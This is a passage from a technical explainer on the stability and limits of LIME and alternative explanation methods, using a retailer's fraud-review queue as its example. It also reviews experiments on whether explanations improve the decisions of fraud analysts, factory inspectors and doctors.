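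With LIME, the gap between the two kinds of comparison was much smaller, at 0.078 instead of 0.26 with SHAP, though on only five datasets. Thackshanaramana attributes this to LIME fitting a linear formula to every model, which smooths out some of the differences. The SHAP comparison also used different estimators for the trees and the logistic regression, which may explain part of the larger gap. The models differed slightly in accuracy too, with the logistic regression averaging 79% on test data and the tree-based models about 82%.

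The study also left out every case on which the models disagreed, about a third of the total. Those probably include many edge cases, so the figures are weak evidence about orders in a review band.

Retraining the same type of model can also change the reasons. Thackshanaramana reports perfect agreement between XGBoost models trained with different seeds, but XGBoost doesn't use random sampling by default, so the models were probably identical. Pairs of neural networks had an average correlation of only 0.55. Hwang and colleagues found that on datasets of a few hundred cases, retraining usually changed SHAP explanations more than re-running SHAP did, but on datasets of about 45,000, re-running SHAP usually changed them more.

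In *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Explanations*, Schulz, Poyiadzi and Santos-Rodriguez (2021) separated the effect of LIME's random sampling from the effect of the choice of model. They trained five neural networks to recognise objects and divided one picture of a bird into eight patches. In one test, they ran LIME 100 times with new altered copies of the picture each time. In the other, they kept the same copies but had a randomly chosen network score them in each run. On average, one patch ranked first in both tests and another ranked last, while the order of the rest was unclear. One picture is weak evidence, but any organisation that trains several candidate models could repeat the test on its own cases.

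A change in a LIME explanation may be correct if it comes from a change in the model rather than from random noise. If the retailer replaces its random forest, the new bars should describe the new model. Analysts who have learned what the old bars usually meant would need to be told about the replacement.

### Remedies for unstable explanations

The easiest remedy is to fix the seed, so that the analyst sees the same chart on every reload and an auditor can reproduce it later. This does not make the explanation more accurate. In the worked example, 24% of seeds put the two features in the wrong order, and if one of those seeds is fixed, the chart shows the wrong order every time.

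Patel's experiment shows that testing LIME with a fixed seed would overstate its stability. When LIME used the same seed for exact and rounded ages, the two feature rankings had a typical correlation of at least 0.986. When the input stayed the same and only the seed changed, the correlation was 0.944. A fixed seed also allows abuse, because a company that tried five seeds would have about a 75% chance of finding at least one that put its preferred feature first.

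Schulz and colleagues found that LIME runs agreed more closely when each used more copies. Comparing more runs did not improve agreement, but it gave a more precise estimate of how much the runs disagreed. Averaging the coefficients from several runs has roughly the same effect as doing one run with all their copies, and the analyst can use the spread between runs to judge how far to trust each bar.

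*Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) describes running LIME 20 times for each of two patients. Clinicians discussed these patients' heart attack risk in workshops. At three seconds each, 20 LIME runs for each of the 1,470 orders in the retailer's review band would take one laptop about 24 hours.

Before selecting a feature, Stabilized-LIME uses a statistical test to check whether that feature is really ahead of the other candidates, and draws more copies only if the lead could be due to chance. Separating two features with almost equal influence could require an enormous number of copies, so the software needs a limit. When it reaches that limit, showing the two as tied would be more honest than ranking them.

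BayLIME, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2021, combines the copies with prior estimates of the coefficients. If the prior and the copies have equal weight, random errors halve, but every coefficient also moves halfway towards its prior. With a prior of 0.05 for both features in the worked example, the averages become 0.085 and 0.075. The gap between them also halves, so the features still swap order in 24% of runs. BayLIME improves the ranking only if the priors contain information about which feature matters more.

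GLIME changes the sampling by drawing copies from a distribution around the case, which improves both stability and local fidelity, according to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*. This helps because standard LIME with a narrow kernel gives most copies very little weight. If 500 copies have a weight of 1 and 4,500 have a weight of 0.01, the fit is about as noisy as one with 594 equally weighted copies. Khadka and colleagues explain that US-LIME also changes the sampling, but favours copies the model is uncertain about.

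*OptiLIME* (2020) describes a variant that eliminates the randomness by using real training cases similar to the one under review instead of random copies. It gives the same explanation every time, but may approximate the model badly where training cases are scarce. For the $90,000 order, the most similar training cases cost less than $5,000, so the analyst would get a stable explanation based on very different orders.

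## Is another local method a better choice than LIME?

For a model built from decision trees, such as the retailer's random forest, TreeSHAP is usually a better choice than LIME because it gives the same explanation each time it is run on the same case. It can still mislead an analyst about combinations of features. An analyst with a specific question will get a more reliable answer by changing one input and rerunning the model.

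| Method | What the reviewer learns | What it needs | Cost per case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | How the gap between this score and a baseline score divides among the features | The model's scores and some background cases | Often tens of thousands of queries | Bars depend on the background cases |
| TreeSHAP | The same | The trees themselves | One calculation, no queries | Works only for tree models |
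| Anchors | A rule under which the decision almost always stays the same | The model's decisions | Often thousands of queries | Rules get long near the boundary |
| Counterfactual | A small change that would switch the decision | The model's decisions | A search of varying length | Many answers are equally valid |
| Rerunning the model | The score after one exact change | The model's scores | One query per change | The reviewer has to know what to try |

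### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values with the same kind of weighted regression as LIME, but with different weights. If a case has *M* parts, a copy that keeps *s* of them gets the weight

(*M* − 1) / (*C*(*M*, *s*) × *s* × (*M* − *s*)),

where *C*(*M*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* parts from *M*. With six parts, a copy that keeps five weighs 1/6, a copy that keeps three weighs 1/36, and a copy that keeps only one weighs 1/6 again. LIME would give that last copy the lowest weight of the three. KernelSHAP is therefore local only in the sense that it explains one case, because copies that barely resemble the case count as much as near-identical ones.

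The formula gives infinite weight to the copy that keeps everything and the copy that keeps nothing, so the surrogate must match the model on both. In the example with two warning signs, it must give 0.55 with both signs and 0.10 with neither, so the bars must add up to 0.45. The best fit to the other two scores gives 0.25 for the new device and 0.20 for the address mismatch, which are the Shapley values calculated earlier. LIME's bars add up to 0.57. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced KernelSHAP, explains that LIME's rule-of-thumb settings do not produce Shapley values.

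*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes TreeSHAP, which calculates Shapley values exactly. To find the average score when only some features are known, TreeSHAP follows each tree from the top. If a question is about a known feature, it follows the branch that matches the order. Otherwise, it takes a weighted average of both branches. Repeating this for every possible set of the retailer's 111 features would mean doing it about 2.6 × 10<sup>33</sup> times. TreeSHAP avoids this by reorganising the calculation so that the work grows with *T* × *L* × *D*², where *T* is the number of trees, *L* the number of leaves per tree and *D* the maximum depth. For 1,000 trees with 1,000 leaves each and a depth of 10, that is about 100 million steps, which a computer can do quickly.

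TreeSHAP doesn't use random sampling, so reloading the page cannot change the bars, but its explanations can still be unhelpful. The earlier model adds 300 points when the account is in the youngest quarter and the order value is in the top quarter. The order under review has a young account and a low value. If the two features are independent and the baseline is the average order, the Shapley values are +28 for the young account and −47 for the low value. Like LIME, TreeSHAP gives the young account a red bar, although changing the account's age would not change this order's score.

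Correlated features also cause problems. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish two ways to handle a missing feature. The *interventional* version fills it in from other cases regardless of the remaining features, so it can create impossible orders, as LIME does. The *conditional* version uses only values that fit the remaining features, but it can then give a bar to a feature the model ignores because it is correlated with one the model uses. They recommend interventional TreeSHAP as the default for tabular data, supplemented by the conditional version when the correlation is meaningful.

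### What SHAP values cannot settle

An analyst might take a positive bar to mean that raising the feature would raise the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that SHAP values cannot reliably answer questions of this kind. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- A *complete* method's attributions add up to the case's score minus the average score over the baseline cases.
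- A *linear* method treats features separately when the model does. If the model's output is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's gradients along a path from a baseline to the case.

Suppose a user wants to know which of two behaviours the model shows when feature *j* moves by up to δ from its value in the case. The score might rise in one and fall in the other. The user applies some test that looks only at the attribution. The test's *specificity* is its probability of correctly reporting the first behaviour, and its *sensitivity* is its probability of correctly reporting the second. Both refer to the model on which the test does worst. For every complete and linear method and every such test,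 the theorem gives

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin flip scores 0.5 on both, so it already reaches this limit. The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously over a range wider than the neighbourhood, and some baseline cases lie in that range but outside the neighbourhood. Second, the possible models include ones that combine either behaviour near the case with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption.

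The earlier five-value example shows why the theorem holds. With one feature, the SHAP value is the case's score minus the average score. The model's outputs were 0.9, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, with the case in the middle, so the case's score and the average are both 0.5 and the SHAP value is zero. A mirror-image model with outputs of 0.1, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 also gives zero. Near the case, the score rises with *x* in the first model and falls in the second, but a user who sees only the SHAP value cannot tell which model produced it. The proof generalizes this by adjusting two models far from the case until their attributions match.

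A random forest does not strictly meet the second assumption, because its output changes in steps. But the example requires only two models with the same score at the case and the same average, and two forests can easily match on both.

The theorem does not apply to LIME, which Bilodeau and colleagues list among the methods that are not complete and linear. Sarpong and Commey overstate the result when they describe it as a limit on every attribution method. LIME gets the direction right for both five-value models with a narrow kernel, but wrong for both with equal weights. It can therefore distinguish the two models, but whether it describes them correctly depends on the kernel width.

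Bilodeau and colleagues also used neural networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets to test whether explanation methods could show if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. LIME and two gradient methods sometimes did much better than guessing on the tabular data, but failed in many cases. No method did well on images. The LIME in these tests drew its copies from a bell curve around the case, so its successes may not apply to the default LIME software for tables.

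Their advice is to define the question precisely and then answer it by running the model on altered inputs.

### Changing an input and rerunning the model

For the lens order, the analyst could change the time since the card's last order from nine minutes to three days. The score would drop from 560 to 480, which is low enough for automatic approval. This result cannot misdescribe the model because it is the model's own score.

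A query can also distinguish the two fraud models that had the same LIME bars in the earlier example, because removing either warning sign leaves a much lower score in the first model than in the second.

A single query covers only one alternative value. To search a whole range, Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the output changes at most *L* times as fast as the feature. If the output changes by at least ε somewhere within a distance δ, then *n* random queries detect it with a probability of at least

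1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))<sup>*n*</sup>,

and they never report a change where there is none. With *L* = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries are enough for a 92% chance. But the number grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 for ten features. A forest's sudden steps break the speed assumption. On the other hand, its score can change only at the thresholds in its trees, so software that can read the trees could check every step for one feature.

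The main drawback is that the analyst has to decide which inputs to change. With 111 features, a TreeSHAP or LIME chart could suggest where to start, and the analyst could then check the suggestion by rerunning the model. The analyst also has to avoid creating impossible orders. An analyst who already suspects fraud could keep changing inputs until a score seems to confirm it.

### Counterfactuals

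A *counterfactual* explanation automates the search. The software looks for the altered order *x′* that is closest to the real order *x* but gets a different decision:

minimise distance(*x*, *x′*) subject to *f*(*x′*) < 500.

The screen might then show "approved if the amount were under $80" or, for the lens order, "approved if the card's last order had been three days earlier". Such a statement is true if the software checks the result with the model.

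It may be one of many true statements, however. Suppose the cut-off for approval in the two-sign example is 0.30. In the first model, either a familiar device or matching addresses would be enough for approval. An analyst who sees only one of these options might not realise that the other exists. Which one the software shows depends on how it measures distance, for example whether it treats an order that is $50 cheaper as a smaller change than an account that is a year older.

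Counterfactuals can also be trivial for ambiguous cases. If an order scores 501, the nearest alternative may be the same order for $1 less. The analyst would learn that the order is close to the cut-off, which the score already showed, but not why. A counterfactual may be more useful to a customer whose order the system has rejected, and it is close to what the Court suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

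### Anchors

A LIME chart does not show which other cases its bars apply to. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives the example of a film review in which "not" counts towards a positive verdict because it appears in "not bad". A reader might wrongly expect "not" to be positive in "not good" too.

One alternative to LIME is an if-then rule called an *anchor*. The case must satisfy the rule, and the model must give the same decision for at least a chosen share of altered copies that also satisfy it. That share is 95% in the published examples. For "This movie is not bad", the anchor is the pair of words "not" and "bad". For one loan model, a credit score of 649 or below was enough to predict a bad loan. For scores from 649 to 699, the rule for a good loan also required a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000.

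The program starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, choosing whichever makes the decision most predictable. It draws more copies only when the best candidate is still unclear. If 59 copies in a row get the same decision, that gives 95% confidence that the rule holds at least 95% of the time. But if the rule actually holds 96% of the time, confirming that it meets the 95% level takes about 1,000 copies, and the program may have to compare more than 100 candidate conditions at each step.

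Anchors handle combinations of features well. In the two-sign example, the rule for a score above 0.50 would be "new device and address mismatch", a combination the LIME bars obscured. For tabular data, the program also copies the features outside the rule together from one real case, so their values stay consistent with each other.

But Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that anchors for cases near the boundary may be longer. A small change can move an order out of the retailer's review band, so a rule that keeps it there might need a dozen conditions and apply to hardly any other order. The Alan Turing Institute adds that the program has to divide continuous features into ranges, as LIME does by default, and may find no suitable rule.

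### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with which signs. Almost none compared the numbers themselves, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value measure different things.

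Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into scores. *Feature agreement* is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, and *rank agreement* counts only those in the same position in both. For example, LIME's top three for the lens order might be the nine-minute gap, the account age and the address distance, while SHAP's might be the account age, the nine-minute gap and the email address. Feature agreement would be two-thirds, but rank agreement would be zero.

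Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on Compas, the criminal reoffending data, ten of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several people. Disagreement was generally stronger on German credit data, which has 20 features, compared with seven in Compas. For news articles, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. However, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on images divided into large patches, with a feature agreement of 0.95. The researchers used enough samples that adding more barely changed the explanations, so random noise explains little of the disagreement between methods.

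In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners chose between conflicting explanations of the Compas network. When KernelSHAP was an option, they chose it 67% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave were about a method's theory or publication date, and another third were about how well the explanation matched their intuition. Another 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Of these, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and two suggested measuring something such as fidelity.

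Choosing between explanations by intuition is risky in a review queue. If analysts keep whichever explanation matches their expectations, they will discard the one that could have shown the model relying on something unexpected.

When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that both explain the same output using the same features, then comparing their baselines and how they treat missing features, and then measuring the sampling error in each. If all of these match, the disagreement is substantive. An analyst has no time for this, so the organisation should do it before choosing a method. On an individual order, the analyst can rerun the model for the disputed feature.

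### Which method does well where

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) compared methods on synthetic data, where the important features were known. Each of the three tasks had 20 features, of which only five or six affected the outcome. The table shows the share of the truly most important features that each method ranked at the top. The last column shows the share expected from random picking.

| How the features affect the outcome | LIME | SHAP | AGOP-IxG | Random |
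|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums | 0.915 | 0.801 | 0.895 | 0.25 |
| Mostly curves | 0.423 | 0.515 | 0.514 | 0.25 |
| Mostly products of two features | 0.367 | 0.478 | 0.521 | 0.30 |

LIME did best when the features' effects added up, but was barely better than random picking when the effects depended on combinations of features. A version of SHAP for neural networks took about 33 seconds per 1,000 cases, while LIME took 15. Katakam's own method, AGOP-IxG, needs the model's gradients, so it would not work on the retailer's forest.

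The benchmark included no tree models and few edge cases. It left out every case the network got wrong, and the network's average confidence was about 98%. It scored explanations against the formula that generated the data, so a method could score lower for accurately describing a network that had learned something slightly different. On two real datasets, Katakam averaged the explanations into global rankings and found almost no difference between the methods.

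Sarpong and Commey consider LIME and KernelSHAP competitive for tabular models that are not built from trees. Katakam's results suggest relying on this assessment of LIME only for models in which combinations of features matter little. An organisation can check its own model by changing features in pairs and testing whether the combined effect equals the sum of the separate effects.

### Large language models

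Suppose a large language model reads a 98-sentence refund policy and concludes that a customer does not qualify. A reviewer may want to know which sentences led to that answer.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) adapts LIME's approach to this problem. The program makes copies of the text with random sets of sentences deleted, then measures how likely the model is to give its original answer from each copy. It converts each probability *p* to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which has no upper or lower limit, and fits a linear formula to the results with Lasso. Each sentence's coefficient is its score. Unlike LIME, the program gives every copy equal weight.

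The amount of computation matters more here than in a fraud queue, because the model has to process a long text for every query. In one example with 98 sentences, ContextCite needed only 32 copies because few sentences affected the answer. If the policy is 2,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), 32 copies with half the sentences missing total about 32,000 tokens. LIME's default of 5,000 copies would total about 5 million.

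Deleting one sentence at a time would take 98 queries and could miss repeated information. If two sentences state the same rule, deleting only one changes little, so both look unimportant. ContextCite sometimes deletes both, so it can detect their effect. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes ways to reduce the computation needed for one-at-a-time deletion, including substituting a smaller model, but smaller substitutes match the original model's attributions less closely.

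A high score means that a sentence led to the answer, whether or not the sentence supports it. If the policy allows returns within 30 days of delivery and the model misread this as 30 days from purchase, the sentence containing the rule should score highly, and the reviewer could spot the mistake by reading it. A citation method that searches for supporting text might find nothing.

ContextCite needs the probability of a given answer, which a service that returns only text does not provide. It also explains only the exact wording of an answer, so deleting a sentence might make "The customer does not qualify" less likely only because the model would write "This purchase is not eligible" instead. Having the model give a one-word verdict reduces this problem. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two fairly small models from 2024, and in 2026 Sarpong and Commey still describe attribution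 for large language models as largely an open problem.

The reviewer can also delete a suspicious sentence and rerun the model. But a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so the reviewer would need several answers with the sentence and several without it.

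## Do professional reviewers decide better with LIME explanations?

In two experiments with professional fraud analysts, LIME explanations did not clearly improve decisions compared with the score alone. Both experiments used the same three analysts and real orders from the retailer's review band. Explanations have helped professionals in some other jobs, mainly where the reviewer could check the explanation quickly.

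### The 2021 experiment

Jesus and colleagues took 1,300 orders from November 2019, chosen so that half were fraudulent. The analysts first saw only the data for each order, then the data and the score, and finally the data, the score and an explanation. The explanation came from LIME, TreeSHAP or TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter credits each feature with the changes in the score along an order's path through the trees. The first two stages used 200 orders each, and the third used 300 for each explanation method. The analysts could approve or reject an order but not escalate it.

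| What the analysts saw | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | Honest orders rejected | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |

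Analysts who saw the score without an explanation got about half of these orders right, as they would have by guessing. Jesus and colleagues suggest this is because every order in the sample had a score near the cut-offs, where the model is least certain.

Adding LIME to the score brought accuracy back up by 7.6 percentage points, but this gain was not statistically significant. With samples of 200 and 300 orders, a rough 90% interval for the gain runs from zero to 15 points, so LIME may have helped a good deal or not at all.

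### Nearly the same chart every time

LIME used only 34 of the 111 available features across all its explanations, and one feature appeared in 89.7% of them. TreeSHAP used 89 features. TreeInterpreter used 107, and its most common feature appeared in 45.3% of its explanations. One would expect LIME's narrow range if its sampling favours features with global influence over those with local influence. An analyst who sees the same feature in nearly every explanation learns little about what distinguishes one order from another.

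After each explanation, the analysts rated whether it had helped them decide faster, and they rated LIME significantly lower than the other two methods.

The analysts agreed with each other most when they used LIME. Two analysts who reviewed the same order reached the same decision 84.6% of the time with LIME, 76.7% with data only and 63.3% with the score alone. These figures are imprecise because only about one order in eight went to all three analysts. The agreement also doesn't show that the analysts were accurate, since they missed 73% of the frauds when they had LIME. Giving everyone nearly the same chart could make their decisions more alike without improving them.

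### The 2022 experiment

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the test in a setting closer to the analysts' normal work. About 15% of the orders were fraudulent, as in the real queue, and the analysts could now escalate an order. Each condition had 500 orders the analysts had not seen.

The researchers also added two placebos. One was a chart of features picked at random from the model. The other showed irrelevant facts, such as the last two digits of the card number or whether the price contained a 4, each coloured red or green at random. If real explanations help because of what they contain, analysts should do better with them than with the placebos.

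| What the analysts saw | Percent dollar regret | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | Honest orders rejected | Orders escalated | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51.3 |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 65.6 |
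| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 57.7 |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 62.2 |

No explanation method significantly improved accuracy or regret over the score alone, and the placebos did about as well as the real explanations.

LIME had the highest accuracy in the table and the worst regret. Accuracy is a poor guide here because an analyst who approved every order would be right 85% of the time, which is higher than any accuracy in the table.

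### Percent dollar regret

*Percent dollar regret* is the share of the retailer's possible revenue that wrong decisions lose. It gives more weight to expensive orders and to missed frauds. Amarasinghe and colleagues chose the weights using past transactions and the analysts' advice. For the $420 lens order, they work out as follows:

- Approving the order if it is honest is worth $1,680, which is the $420 sale plus three times that in future purchases.
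- Rejecting it if it is honest costs $336. The retailer has a 50% chance of losing the $420 sale and a 10% chance of losing the $1,260 of future purchases.
- Approving it if it is fraudulent costs $1,260, or three times its price, because the retailer loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud.
- Rejecting it if it is fraudulent neither earns nor costs anything.

Regret is the total cost of the mistakes divided by the total value of the honest orders. Escalated orders count as correct decisions. If fraudulent and honest orders have the same average price, approving everything would give a regret of about 13%.

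The published formula adds the weight for missed frauds to the regret but gives that weight as −3, so missing a fraud would lower the regret. The actual calculation probably used +3. If all orders had the same price, the error rates for the score alone would give a regret of 9.1% with +3, close to the reported 8.9%, but −4.3% with −3.

The main result depends little on the exact weights. Amarasinghe and colleagues tried many combinations, with a missed fraud costing one to six times the order's price, and none produced a significant difference in regret between conditions.

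LIME's poor regret may be partly due to chance. Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, reanalysed the data and calculated how the fraud model would have done without analysts. Its regret was 16.4% on the orders in the LIME condition and 13.3% in the score-only condition, so the LIME orders were probably harder. The analysts cut the model's regret by about 30% in both conditions.

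In the same reanalysis, the 90% intervals for regret run from 8.7% to 14.5% with LIME and from 6.8% to 11.2% with the score alone, so LIME could have done anything from lowering regret by about one percentage point to raising it by about six. A large benefit is unlikely, but a small one is possible.

### More confidence without better decisions

LIME most clearly affected how the analysts felt. They said they were sure of their decision for 12% of orders with data only, 24% with the score, 27% with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. They also rated the available information as high quality for 68% of orders with LIME and 54% with the score alone.

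With the placebo explanations, the reviewers' confidence fell back to about the score-only level. They rated the information below that level, even though they still had the same data and score. They could evidently tell a sensible explanation from a silly one, but they made no better decisions with the sensible ones.

Interviews after the experiment suggest one reason. One analyst stopped using explanations that did not make sense, which made them faster. Another checked every explanation against the data, and the third found that explanations could point to parts of the data worth a closer look. If analysts ignore bad explanations and use good ones to confirm what they would have decided anyway, explanations will change few decisions.

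Analysts were also significantly slower with TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter than with the score alone, but the extra six seconds with LIME were not significant. The times in the table include a ten-minute penalty for each escalated order, which adds about 35 seconds to the data-only average and 13 seconds to the score-only average. Most of the 28 seconds that the score saved therefore came from fewer escalations rather than quicker reading.

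### Why the two experiments differ

The score lowered the analysts' accuracy by 11 points in 2021 but raised it by almost six in 2022. The share of frauds probably explains part of the difference. Analysts who are used to a queue with 15% fraud will approve most orders, and in 2021 they approved about 77% even though half the orders were fraudulent.

One way to test this is to apply the error rates from 2021 to a queue with 15% fraud. Accuracy would be 77% with data only, 72% with the score and 80% with LIME. The data-only figure almost matches the 76.6% measured in 2022. LIME is now more accurate than data only, so the finding that analysts decide best without the model depends on the artificial mix of orders. But the mix cannot explain why the score-only figure is still ten points below the 82.2% measured in 2022. The option to escalate, the analysts' extra experience and chance may all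 have contributed to this gap.

Jesus and colleagues reported that explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over the score alone, but Amarasinghe and colleagues later described that study as finding a significant gain. The two experiments therefore agree more than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest on whether explanations add anything to a score.

### What three analysts can establish

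The three analysts were the only staff available for this queue, so the results apply directly to their work but are weaker evidence about other reviewers. The researchers assigned orders to conditions at random, but every analyst worked in every condition, and 500 decisions by three people are less informative than 500 decisions by 500 people. Amarasinghe and colleagues found that their main results still held after adjusting for differences between the analysts.

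The order of the stages is a bigger problem. In both experiments the analysts saw only the data first, then the score, then explanations. In 2022 TreeSHAP was the first explanation method and the placebos came last. Practice, boredom or a growing habit of approving orders could therefore be mistaken for an effect of the display. The analysts approved 72% of orders with data only, 81% with the score and about 86% with the placebos, and we can't tell how much of that rise would have happened anyway. LIME came after TreeSHAP, so practice could also explain some of its lead in confidence, but not all of it, because confidence dropped again when the placebos appeared.

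Both studies used a significance threshold of 10% instead of the usual 5%. At 10%, one comparison in ten will look significant on average even if nothing has any effect, and the 2022 study made dozens of comparisons. The time saved by the score (*p* = 0.0001) and the extra confidence with LIME (*p* < 0.0001) would easily be significant at either threshold. The score's harm to accuracy in 2021 (*p* = 0.08) would not be significant at 5%.

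The analysts receive feedback on their mistakes in their normal work, but they received none in either experiment. With feedback, they might have learned when an explanation deserves attention.

### Was there anything in the charts to use?

To check whether the LIME charts held useful clues that the analysts missed, Martin and colleagues replaced the analysts with machine-learning models. They trained each model to spot fraud on 1,000 orders, using the same data, score and explanation that an analyst would see, and then tested it on 500 more.

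The LIME explanations made no detectable difference. Regret was 10.3% with LIME and 9.7% with no explanation, a gap well within the margin of error. This is not surprising, because an explanation mainly helps someone who has information the model lacks, and the simulated analysts had none.

Martin and colleagues also removed the order data and left only the score and the chart. With LIME, regret rose from 10.3% to 15.2%. With TreeInterpreter, it hardly changed (7.1% to 7.2%). They think LIME did worse because it kept showing the same feature. A retailer that replaced the raw data with a LIME chart to save time would lose information that its analysts need.

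In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight versions of SHAP on fraud, credit, income and health data to test whether a better choice of method would help. They collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts. None of the versions reliably improved accuracy over showing no explanation, but several made participants more confident. The researchers see this as a warning of automation bias, though higher confidence alone doesn't show that participants accepted wrong scores.

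The same study checked whether common technical measures of explanation quality predicted which explanations reviewers would find useful. Explanations that did better on tests of faithfulness or stability did not seem clearer to reviewers or make them more confident. An organisation therefore cannot assume that an explanation method with better technical scores will help its reviewers more.

The study did not include LIME, and like the earlier work, it involved the fraud-detection firm Feedzai and several of the same authors. Independent evidence from another firm's review queue would be more persuasive than a fourth study from the same group.

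### Heatmaps for factory inspectors and radiologists

The strongest evidence for explanations comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In two experiments, professionals inspected images with the help of a model's score. A randomly chosen half also saw a *heatmap*, which highlights the parts of the image that influenced the score.

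In the first experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland each checked 200 pictures of circuit boards for defects. In the second, 113 radiologists in the United States each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. The table uses *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of faulty cases caught and the share of sound cases passed.

| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | X-rays, score only | X-rays, with heatmap |
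|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Both gains in balanced accuracy were statistically significant, and neither group took longer with the heatmap. Senoner and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and randomly assigned people to conditions, so their design is stronger than that of the fraud experiments.

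Most of the benefit came from people trusting a model that was usually right. The published accuracy figures imply that the model was wrong about only five of the 200 circuit boards and five of the 50 X-rays. Heatmaps led factory workers to follow about ten more correct predictions on average, but to overrule only 0.5 more wrong ones. Radiologists followed about four more correct predictions and overruled slightly fewer wrong ones. Copying every model prediction would have given a balanced accuracy of 95.6% on the circuit boards and 82.2% on the X-rays, close to the averages people achieved with heatmaps.

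This benefit is much smaller in a review band, because analysts mostly get the orders where the model's score is inconclusive, so persuading them to follow the model more often would not help much.

The explanations also differ in how easily a person can check them. The factory heatmap marked places where a board differed from a faultless one, and the worker had a picture of a faultless board for comparison. If the heatmap marked a missing component, the worker could confirm the defect at a glance. A fraud analyst who sees a red bar beside "9 minutes since last order" has to check the card's history, which may not show who placed the order. The heatmap also reduces how much of the image the worker has to search, while the bar marks a feature the analyst can already see on the screen.

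### Doctors and written explanations

Trials with other doctors have had smaller or less certain effects. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images of moles and melanomas. The model's explanations named the features that dermatologists look for and marked where they appeared. Balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the model's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with explanations, a gain of less than half an image per dermatologist, and 20 of the 76 did worse with explanations. The dermatologists had already seen the same images without explanations, so some of the gain may come from a second look.

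In an earlier trial of a similar system, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), clinicians' balanced accuracy rose from 66.2% to 72.3% when they saw the model's diagnosis. Adding explanations did not improve their accuracy further.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each, some with help from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 7.2 percentage points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. But asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also raised its own accuracy from 75% to 80%. In cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every group, the reasoning had no significant effect. A separate analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness did favour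 the reasoning, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the explanation itself.

### Content moderation and security alerts

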